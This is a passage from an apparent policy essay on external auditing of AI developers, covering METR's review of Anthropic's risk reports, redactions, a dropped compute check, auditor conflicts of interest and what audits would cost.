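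The access did expose a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's public report from August, which put the speed-up from AI at a significant amount but less than double. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

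The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. No outsider could have known either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

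Outside reviewers can also find weak reasoning even when the facts are accurate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey Anthropic cited had too small a sample and was poorly framed.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Anthropic's control over the work went beyond redactions. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, but a company that can withdraw a question during an audit has much the same power as one that can declare the question inapplicable.

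Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also notes that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

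In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) criticizes METR more sharply, arguing that it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's later work supports only part of this criticism. An evaluator unwilling to offend Anthropic would hardly have published the finding about the August report, but METR could not insist on the check that Anthropic cancelled. Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company kept its power to require redactions.

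An auditor that depends on a company's fees may fear losing the client. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, which would gain from more demand for audits, although the proposals would restrict auditors as well as developers.

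An index could reduce the conflict of interest by charging every company it scores the same fee and assigning the auditors itself. This would work only if companies agreed to take part, and ten of the 23 that the FMTI team contacted in 2025 ended up without a score.

### What would it cost?

METR's assessment of one subject at one company took about 27 person-weeks. The same effort at each of the 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI would take about seven person-years, far more than most index teams could staff.

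Spot checks would take much less time. If checking one claim takes two days, checking five claims at each of 13 companies would take one person 130 working days, or about half a year. Two days is a guess, and a check could take much longer if a company keeps poor records or argues over access.

Checking against records that someone else has already collected takes even less work. The inspector general could check more than 42,000 falls because Medicare already held the hospitals' bills. For AI, the nearest equivalents are invoices from cloud companies and data-labelling contractors. A scorer would have to persuade each supplier to share them, and suppliers have little reason to risk upsetting a large customer.
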